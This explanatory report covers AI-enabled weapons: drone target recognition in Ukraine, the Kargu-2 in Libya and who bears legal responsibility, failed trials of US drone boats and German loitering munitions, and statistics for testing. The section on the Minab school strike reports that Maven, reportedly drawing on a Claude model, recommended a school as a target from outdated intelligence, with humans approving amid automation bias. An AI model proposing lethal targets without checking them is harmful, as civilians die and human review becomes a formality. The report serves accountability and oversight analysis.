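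The makers say their drones can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometers an hour for VGI-9 and 64 for ZIR. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, apparently from 2025, states that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The September 2026 trial suggests that they can now hit moving targets, at least on a test range. Accuracy was still limited when CSIS did its interviews. Operators expected a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", close enough to hit a tank or a trench but not a chosen spot on it, and an error of a meter or two matters more in a street than in a field.

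Losing track of the target can be worse than hitting a decoy, which mainly wastes a drone. If a marked truck passes behind trees and the software locks onto a different truck on the other side, the drone will strike a vehicle that nobody chose. CSIS mentions difficulty tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets, but the hit rates do not distinguish harmless misses from strikes on the wrong target.

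### Drones said to find their own targets

Ukraine's mid-range drones are harder to classify than the short-range ones. According to the ministry, as reported by Euromaidan Press, an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, and onboard software then takes over navigation and targeting. The software looks for shapes it has learned, puts a tracking marker on a valid target and steers the drone into a dive. Konyk adds that the software locks on automatically when it identifies the "designated equipment or structure".

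Whether a drone is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on how narrowly someone designates its target. A drone sent after one radar at a known position is semi-autonomous, but it is autonomous if it may attack any radar in a given area. A Janes reference work, which Rozouvan cites, describes the Hornet as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, which sounds more like a search for any suitable target. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence maintains that a human operator makes the final decision on which target to select and engage.

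Both descriptions could be true if an operator approves each lock, which would require a working video link as far as 200 kilometers behind the front. They could also be true if the ministry regards choosing the area and the type of target as the final decision, though most advocates of meaningful human control would probably reject that reading. A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass said that most of the Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes to their targets and that people still control some of the drones sent against high-value targets. When a drone flies a programmed route to a known depot, its software does not choose the target.

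The level of autonomy may also change during a flight. Ukraine has said that the drones that hit Russian aircraft in 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to Business Insider. A person was meant to control the drones unless the link failed.

Russia's drones vary in much the same way. The Tyuvik's developers claim that it homes in on targets an operator has chosen, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The long-range Geran can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, which makes it less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam, according to Ukrainian defense adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). This navigation system helps the drone reach a target but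 does not choose one.

The evidence for Russian drones that search for targets comes largely from Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U does this. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (2025), Beskrestnov describes a newly intercepted Russian drone that can find and attack targets on its own. Ukrainian specialists have an interest in raising the alarm, but they can also examine captured drones. An examination can reveal a drone's camera, computer and software, but is much less likely to reveal what instructions the Russian crew gave it or how often drones of that type attack the right target. Hit rates for Russian guided drones do not seem to be public.

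### False alarms among civilian vehicles

A drone that searches for targets can mistake something harmless for enemy equipment, a problem that a drone chasing a marked target mostly avoids. Ukraine's defense ministry reports that its software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in video streams in Delta, the country's military command system. That figure does not measure how often the software labels something harmless as enemy equipment, which can matter more than the detection rate for a weapon that attacks whatever it recognizes.

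Suppose an area holds 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones. The software recognizes 95 percent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for military. On average, it flags 9.5 military vehicles (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 civilian ones (0.02 × 990). A drone that attacked the first vehicle it flagged would therefore hit a civilian one about two times in three, even though the software classifies each kind of vehicle correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

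Patriot had the same difficulty with friendly aircraft. The result depends heavily on the mix of vehicles and on the rate of mistakes:

| Vehicles in the area | Civilian vehicles mistaken | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 990 civilian | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 military, 990 civilian | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 10 military, 10 civilian | 2% | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |

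If a pilot watches soldiers load ammunition into one truck, marks it and lets the software steer, the 990 civilian vehicles hardly matter, because the software only has to follow that truck, not choose a target. The strike can still go wrong if the pilot has misjudged the truck or the software loses track of it, but more civilian traffic on the other side of the area does not make either mistake more likely.

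The example is simplified. It assumes that the pilot makes no errors, though real pilots do. It also treats each mistake as independent, but software that mistakes one van for a military vehicle will probably do the same with every van of that model. A drone sees only part of an area, and planners would send it where they expected military traffic. Developers can also require a closer match before the drone attacks, which reduces false alarms but lets more real targets escape. The example also assumes that every vehicle is plainly military or civilian, but a borrowed van can change status in an afternoon.

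The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. Ukraine uses middle-strike drones to find and attack trucks and vans on Russian supply routes, including some near the occupied city of Mariupol, where civilians presumably drive too. A stretch of front line that civilians have left would be closer to the table's last row.

### Ukraine's own limits

Ukraine's laws and policies did not formally define autonomy or autonomous weapons when CSIS published its paper in March 2025, and Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for any uncrewed system. In practice, people decided whether to engage a target. The ministry still described this as its approach in September 2026, and it refers to ethical principles for using AI in defense. Humanitarian law binds Ukraine regardless, but having a person decide on each strike appears to rest on policy and habit, which a government can change more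 easily than a statute.

Pressure to change this is strong. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agree on replacing people with machines wherever possible. In the long term, they aim to limit human input to engagement decisions. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy thinks AI may start to take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

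Some of Ukraine's most important strikes have involved a lot of human work. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route by itself when CSIS studied it, but its final approach was mainly manual. One operator described receiving a target plan of 15 to 20 pages that laid out the mission minute by minute. Planning in this detail is feasible for a refinery, which stays in one place, but not for each truck on a supply road.

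### From terminal guidance to full autonomy

Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target with the pilot, and it may also reduce stray hits. If one or two guided drones replace eight or nine unguided ones, at least six fewer armed drones could crash short of the target. It is unclear how often those crashes harm civilians. Commanders could also order more strikes because each is cheaper and more reliable, so the net effect is uncertain.

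The main worry is that little would have to change for the drone to choose its own target. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its current guidance is the first of five steps to full autonomy. The later steps are dropping bombs, selecting targets automatically, navigating without GPS, and taking off and landing unaided. The company hopes that pilots will eventually need only to launch the drone and set a waypoint. The drone already carries a camera and computer, and the company has recognition software that runs on very cheap hardware. Letting the drone choose its target might therefore take little more than a software update that replaces the pilot's switch with a rule about how close a match must be.

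An update that removes the pilot's check is much easier to write than to make safe. Software that is wrong two times in three wastes some of the pilot's time if the pilot checks every alarm, but without the pilot it destroys civilian vehicles. An army could therefore reasonably trust its recognition software to suggest targets but not to attack them. Armies may also want less autonomy than the technology allows. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian report on how jamming has driven the use of AI drones, Valle (2026) judges that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

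Terminal guidance weakens the argument that a shortage of skilled pilots justifies full autonomy, because soldiers can learn to use the self-steering functions in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. Jamming is a better argument for full autonomy. Terminal guidance works only if the link lasts until the pilot can see and mark the target, typically from a kilometer or two away. If Russian jammers cut the link before then, the pilot can't mark the target, and the commander has to find another weapon or send a drone that picks its own target.

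## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya and who is legally responsible

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported in document S/2021/229 that one side in Libya's civil war had used drones of this type in 2020. The Panel, which investigates breaches of the UN arms embargo on Libya, called them lethal autonomous weapons. Its report started an international argument about whether a drone had found and attacked people on its own.

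### What the Panel reported

In early 2020 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya, were besieging Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognized Government of National Accord. Turkey sent the government weapons and military advisers, and on March 27 the government announced an offensive. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, government forces "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys with armed drones or with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

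The Panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack and, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out, did not specify whether anyone died. March 2020, Al-Monitor's likely date for the drone's use, is when the offensive began. The Panel's only date for the Kargu-2 itself is May 27, when it identified the drone's transfer to Libya. Because the Panel wrote "or", remotely piloted drones could have carried out some or all of the attacks. Nothing in its account suggests that a Kargu-2 hit civilians, and retreating soldiers are generally lawful targets.

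The phrase about the data link is ambiguous too, because it could also describe a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance, which needs no link once its pilot has marked a target. The word "find" suggests a drone that looks for its own target after launch, but the Panel was describing what the drones could do and did not document a strike in which a drone found its own target. The Panel's account of the campaign also relies partly on confidential military sources, which outsiders cannot check.

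STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. KPBS (2021) said the Kargu-2 can work either autonomously or manually. Both could be right, since a drone can fly and recognize objects by itself but still wait for a person to approve the attack. STM had an interest in denying the claim, but the Panel did not publish enough about any one strike to refute the denial.

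The Panel had stronger evidence about where the drones came from. It listed Turkey as responsible for transferring the Kargu-2 to Libya in violation of the arms embargo, and that finding did not depend on whether a person or the drone had chosen the targets.

### Logs as evidence

Wreckage can identify a drone and video can show what it hit, but neither usually shows whether a person chose the target. A drone may dive at a truck the same way whether an operator marked the truck or the software matched it to a profile.

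A log could settle the question if it recorded the mode the crew selected, the search area and target profile they loaded, each object the software flagged, any approval or cancellation, and the state of the radio link, with a time for each. Investigators would also need the software version and the video the operator saw.

A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it attacks, so the log has to be stored elsewhere. A ground station can record whatever the drone transmits, but a drone is most likely to be operating autonomously when it is jammed, and then it transmits nothing. The station would still have the launch settings and the last commands, which might be enough to show whether anyone had marked a target before the link failed.

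A complete log could record that an operator pressed a button after two seconds, but not whether the operator understood the picture. The log also belongs to the force that launched the drone, which can withhold or perhaps alter it. In Libya, the Panel would have had to request the logs from the people it was accusing of breaking the embargo.

### Who could be guilty of a crime

Suppose a drone like the Kargu-2 is searching for military trucks behind a retreating army when it attacks a minibus and kills a family. Investigators obtain the logs, which show that the software, not a person, picked the minibus.

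The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), could apply to such a strike in Libya because the UN Security Council referred the country to the court in 2011. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge for a conviction unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They have knowledge if they are aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so knowing only that there was a risk is not enough.

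The operator meant to launch the drone, but a prosecutor would have to show that the operator also meant it to hit civilians, or knew that it would. An operator who saw families on the road and launched anyway could be guilty. If the operator honestly believed that only army trucks were using the road, the operator did not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief was careless.

The commander who ordered the launch faces the same test but may have known more about the software. In the invented example from the section on Ukraine, about two of every three vehicles the software flagged were civilian. A commander who knew this and sent one drone would know that it would probably hit a civilian vehicle, but would not be virtually certain of it. If the commander sent ten and the errors were independent, the chance that none would hit a civilian vehicle would be (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000.

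A court might still hesitate to convict, because knowing that some drones will make mistakes is not quite the same as directing an attack at civilians. The Rome Statute separately criminalizes launching an attack while knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but only in international conflicts. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at the US Military Academy, describes the fighting in Libya as an apparently non-international conflict.

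Command responsibility under Article 28 concerns a commander's failure to control other people. Military commanders are guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

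The "should have known" standard is easier to prove than virtual certainty. It could apply to a commander who ignored reports that a drone crew was deliberately attacking civilian cars. It is hard to apply to the minibus case because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. The operator made an honest mistake, and a drone is not a legal person. Even if the court treated the drone as a subordinate, it would still have to decide whether a machine had criminal intent.

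The commander has a weaker legal defence after the first mistaken strike. Someone who learns that the software mistook a minibus for an army truck, and launches again with the same settings, can hardly claim not to have known the risk. Good logs, if someone reads them, would therefore help to prevent repeated mistakes as well as explain them.

A developer who sells faulty recognition software is unlikely to be liable under the Rome Statute, which generally covers people who help with a crime only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. A developer who hid a known fault could still face prosecution or a civil suit under national law. US courts give military contractors a defense against some suits if they built the equipment to the government's specifications and did not conceal dangers they knew about.

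The official who approved the drone for use may have seen the test results and may understand its error rate better than anyone in the field. Approving it despite bad results could be reckless. However, the duty to review new weapons belongs to the state, and a poor review is not in itself an international crime. It can still be an offence under national military law, for example dereliction of duty. It can also be hard to say whose failure mattered most, as with the known but uncorrected fault in the Patriot missile system.

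### What the state owes

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if none of their members is guilty of a crime. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001, and courts widely treat the main ones as customary law. The rules attribute soldiers' conduct to their state, even when the soldiers exceed their orders. Where Additional Protocol I applies, it also makes a party to a conflict liable for compensation if its forces break the Protocol's rules.

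An injured state would have to prove a violation, though usually not what any particular officer intended. A reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution and a fault that no test had revealed led the drone to the minibus, the commander's state might owe the family nothing.

Legal responsibility also depends on whose forces operated the drone. Libya would normally be responsible for a Libyan government crew and Turkey for a Turkish one. Turkey might also be responsible if it knowingly helped Libyan forces break the law. A victim's family would then have to find a court that could hear their claim. State immunity generally stops one country's courts from hearing claims over another country's military operations, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

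### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which was about learning machines in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that its makers did not write and its operators may be unable to inspect.
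3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control some of what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Nobody, then, is responsible for that part of its behavior.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that the programmers are not responsible if they told the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and that the commander is not responsible if the weapon's choices no longer follow from the commander's orders. He also argued that punishing the weapon makes no sense, because a machine cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

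The conclusion is hard to reject if the premises are true, but the second premise does not fit most current drones well. Engineers usually train a drone's recognition software before deployment, and it then stays the same until they update it. Even if nobody can predict that it will misidentify a particular minibus, testers can estimate how often it makes that kind of mistake. Gunners can't predict exactly where each shell will land either, but we still hold them and their commanders responsible for where they aim. Sparrow was mainly concerned with much more autonomous machines, and he recognized that commanders could be responsible for using simpler ones.

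The first premise is plausible for blame but less so for compensation. In many places a dog's owner has to compensate the person bitten, even if the owner could not have foreseen the bite. Having to pay does not mean that the owner did anything morally wrong.

Another gap in responsibility would exist even without machine learning. In the minibus case, the commander, the developer and the approving official could each have been somewhat careless without intending or expecting the family's death. International criminal law often cannot hold anyone responsible in such cases, and the same would be true if a person had misread the video.

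### Three ways to fill the gap

One reply is that the commander who launches the drone is responsible for what it does. This is close to the ICRC's view of a commander's duties at launch, and it implies that a commander who can't predict the drone's behavior well enough shouldn't launch it.

This seems morally right for a commander who sets too large a search area or ignores a poor test record. It works less well in a criminal court, because breaking a duty of care does not establish intent. It also fails if the commander relied on good test results that turned out to be misleading. Punishing that commander would assign blame without showing that anyone was at fault. Hawley thought the Army board did much the same when it recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director.

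Another proposal is to make it a crime to act recklessly, that is, to consciously take a serious and unjustified risk. A commander who sent out a single drone knowing it would probably hit a civilian vehicle would then be much easier to convict. Additional Protocol I already makes certain attacks a grave breach if someone commits them "wilfully", and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word to include recklessness when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo.

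The ICC would probably need an amendment to Article 30 to apply a recklessness standard generally, and such an amendment takes effect only after seven-eighths of the member states ratify it. National legislatures could act sooner. The standard would still not cover a commander who had no idea of the risk. It could also give officers a reason not to ask about error rates, unless the law punished them for failing to find out.

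In *War Torts* (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law caused by autonomous weapons, even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Making the state pay would give it a reason to test its weapons and limit their use, and it is better placed than any soldier to do both.

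This proposal is probably the most useful of the three for the family in the minibus. They would need to show whose drone it was and what it did, but not what anyone was thinking. The UN Panel traced the Kargu-2 to its supplier, although showing who operated a particular drone would be harder. The proposal does less for people who want to see a wrongdoer punished, and a rich state might treat compensation as a cost of fighting. The greater difficulty is that states would have to accept liability and give victims somewhere to claim compensation.

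### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike greatly weakened the case that a person's approval is enough to settle these questions. The missile was not an autonomous drone, and the argument about AI concerns how the school became a target.

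US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision support system. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture, and proposed which unit should strike a target and how. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, which was part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

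The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets in advance.

O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168.

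Most accounts agree that the US was using outdated intelligence. Sources cited by Egypt Independent said the military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school there, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Accounts differ on why nobody corrected the error. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information properly. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were reportedly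 built into the software the Pentagon used to develop targets. The difference matters legally because ignoring repeated warnings is much closer to recklessness than missing a note, which sounds like negligence.

The role of AI is also in dispute. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review lists reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Semafor's sources blamed people instead. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and says retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

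These accounts may all be partly true. Software that receives an old record of a naval base can recommend a school as a target, and a person who sees the same record has little reason to object. Automation bias could make that person less likely to check. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

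That month, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US may still not have known that the building was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as saying that the US acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessness, and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence".

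The mission therefore used a standard that the ICC would probably not apply under Article 30. The mission's report is not legally binding, and its threshold of "reasonable grounds" is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26, according to O'Connor. Investigators had submitted them to US Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an openly partisan account, relays a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defense secretary had told staff to expect no release before the November 3 elections. The head of Central Command said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American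 missile, according to Shalev, but as of September the administration had not directly accepted responsibility.

The missing evidence is different from that in Libya. A Kargu-2 destroys whatever it has recorded on board, but Maven was not on the missile. Its records could show whether it recommended the school, which warnings it displayed and who approved the strike, but the US government controls them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

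## Trial failures in US drone boats and German attack drones

In 2025 the US Navy had two accidents with uncrewed boats during trials off California, and a German attack drone reportedly hit nothing in four strike attempts in front of British and German forces. Both governments wanted such systems quickly and placed large orders within months, though Germany's parliament made most of the German order depend on further tests.

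### Two accidents off California

The Navy was testing small boats from two rival companies. BlackSea Technologies makes the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and Saronic makes the 24-foot Corsair. Each can carry about 1,000 pounds.

On June 23, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat shot past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. It paused the activity and added safety procedures.

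The other accident came a few weeks later, in a test to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat was Saronic's and the other was BlackSea's, according to a Reuters investigation published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The investigation also identified the boat in the June accident as BlackSea's, which the Navy had declined to confirm.

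A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation rests on one anonymous source, but it is plausible because different companies supplied the boats and some of the software that controlled them. For example, the autonomy software might send a speed command while a boat's own controller is on standby. If the controller stores the command and carries it out when someone reactivates the system, the boat will accelerate unexpectedly even though each program has worked as designed. Nobody has said that this happened in June. Whatever sent the command, a physical cutoff on the engine during the tow would probably have prevented the capsizing.

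The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters on the accidents. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. An L3Harris executive said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. Reuters did not establish that this software caused either accident.

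### From trials to combat

Production of the boats started before the accidents and continued after them. The Navy awarded a production contract for the GARC in July 2024, but its fact file *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025), from two months after the capsizing, still described the Navy as "experimenting" with the boat. By September 2025, BlackSea was building one a day, according to Wilson's *BlackSea Technologies enters MASC competition with new USV family* (2025). Saronic won a $392 million production contract for the Corsair, which went from prototype to production in less than a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *Saronic Secures $392M Unmanned-Vessel Contract From the U.S. Navy* (2025).

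Both boats have since been used in war. In March 2026 a US Central Command spokesperson said that GARCs had spent more than 450 hours on patrol in the war with Iran and covered more than 2,200 nautical miles, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026). They averaged about 5 knots, less than a quarter of the 22 knots that BlackSea advertises, so the patrols did little to test how well the boats avoid obstacles at speed. The GARC's first live-fire exercise was on July 17, when the Navy used one in sinking a retired warship off Hawaii. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) also reports that three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base that month, in the first American use of sea drones in combat. By October, the Greek navy was testing Corsairs and had asked the United States about buying more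 than 30 (Mitsopoulos, 2026, *Hellenic Navy Tests SARONIC's Corsair USV Ahead of Major Order*).

The Navy was more cautious with its larger drone ships, ordering them only after sea trials. It chose seven companies for the trials in June 2026 (MarineLink, 2026, *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program*). Saronic's 180-foot Marauder went through more than 140 test scenarios (Schuler, 2026, *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*). In September the Navy picked Saronic and two other firms to build 30 ships at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). Saronic was already building three more Marauders when the first was entering trials, so the company carried much of the risk that the design would fail.

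### The US drive to buy in mass

The small boats are part of a wider effort to buy cheap uncrewed systems. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion program to buy thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. Military leaders wanted swarms that could hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. They had seen what Ukraine's sea drones did to Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Those drones cost about $250,000 each, and people mostly steer them by remote control. According to Reuters, the US wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. It was trying to buy them in bulk before anyone had shown that they worked.

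The Pentagon has reorganized this effort repeatedly. In 2025 it moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command. That year the Navy dismissed the admiral who led its drone-boat purchasing office, after the Navy's inspector general substantiated a complaint, and the office came under review. In the summer of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to Pentagon leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

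In September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he intends to link purchasing with operations. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a model in which front-line units have more say over spending and work with companies to make changes in short cycles. Each armed service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team preparing the command plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the team's memo, which Vincent obtained, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

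The Pentagon cut the office that checks its weapons while it was speeding up purchases. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support, arguing that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere. The cuts leave fewer independent people to review test results for the purchases that followed. They can hardly explain the accidents a few weeks later, which happened in early experiments that the office probably had little to do with.

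### The missed targets in Kenya and Germany

Virtus, from the Berlin company Stark, is a loitering munition that takes off vertically and can fly for up to 90 minutes. In October 2025 it failed twice in an evaluation by the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Days later it missed both of its targets during Haraka Storm, an exercise at a British Army base in Kenya, and one of the drones caught fire on impact after a battery malfunction. The Financial Times first reported the failures, and The Jerusalem Post summarized its report. The battery malfunction does not explain the misses, and it is unclear whether the guidance software, the radio link or the operator caused them.

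Stark replied that the trials were experimental and that its critics did not understand how companies develop defense technology. It also said it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Both accounts can be true if most of those missions did not involve a strike. Helsing, another German company, completed its demonstrations in Kenya.

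The reported results were very different by December. General Carsten Breuer, the head of the Bundeswehr, said that Virtus and Helsing's HX-2 had both destroyed their targets more than 90 percent of the time in recent tests, according to United24 Media. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the tests took place at the Altmark training center in Germany.

If Virtus had already had a 90 percent hit rate in October, the chance of four straight misses would have been 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Stark must have improved the drone a great deal in two months, or the December trials were easier, or both. But four attempts are too few to prove that the October version was hopeless, since a drone that hits half the time would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Breuer's figure is also hard to interpret because the reports of it don't give the number of attempts. Showing with 95 percent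 confidence that a drone hits more than 90 percent of the time takes at least 29 attempts without a miss.

### What the Bundestag required

Stark and Helsing had to show that their systems could fly and their warheads could detonate before they could win a contract, according to Resilience Media. Stark says its warhead went through 800 millimeters of armor steel, more than the Bundeswehr required.

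On February 25, 2026, the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved initial orders worth about €540 million, split between the two companies. It capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for anything beyond that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The Defense Ministry must also report to parliament on future spending under the seven-year agreements, according to DroneXL (2026). In April, the committee added Rheinmetall's FV-014 as a third system, Janes reported.

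The most important condition was that the Bundeswehr may buy drones for regular service only after they pass qualification, the full set of proofs that a system is safe and works as specified. So far its firm orders cover only the drones it needs for those tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). STARK (2026) expects to deliver several thousand systems within two years of passing qualification.

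Virtus completed its trials with live warheads in late August and HX-2 in mid-November. *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), a Bundeswehr text published by CPM Defence Network, describes these trials as one part of a qualification process that was still under way. The contracts allow development, testing and preparation for service to overlap, and they include criteria for ending the purchase. The Bundeswehr planned to receive its first drones for training before the end of 2026 and to equip a brigade in Lithuania from 2027.

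Other buyers do not have to wait for Germany's results. A Danish reconnaissance unit had finished training to operate the Virtus by early December, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

### How testers examine autonomy

Simulation usually comes first. Engineers connect the drone's real software to artificial or recorded sensor data and can run thousands of missions overnight, varying the light, the weather and the target. This is the cheapest way to find situations in which the software is close to a wrong decision. But a simulation contains only the faults that somebody thought to include. If the simulated link between a boat and its autonomy software always works, more runs won't reveal the kind of communication failure that Reuters' source described.

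Controlled trials use the real weapon against known targets on a test range, so that testers can change one condition at a time. The live-warhead trials were controlled trials, held largely at the Bundeswehr's test center in Meppen, which has a firing range of about 200 square kilometers. They concentrated on the part of the attack from the approach to the explosion. They could show that a drone reaches and destroys a target, but they were not designed to test how well an operator or the software distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

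In realistic trials, which militaries call operational tests, ordinary soldiers rather than the company's engineers operate the weapon. The trials include jamming, decoys, bad weather and tired operators. If the drone recognizes targets, testers also need to include many objects it should not attack, because they can't find out whether the software would attack a bus if the range has only tanks on it.

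After the weapon enters service, the force continues to monitor it by comparing mission logs with the test results, and restricts its use if it performs worse than expected. Logs are easier to recover from a patrol boat that returns to base than from a loitering munition, which is usually destroyed when it strikes.

### What clean trials can prove

A drone that never attacks the wrong object in *n* independent trials could still have a true failure rate, *p*, above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

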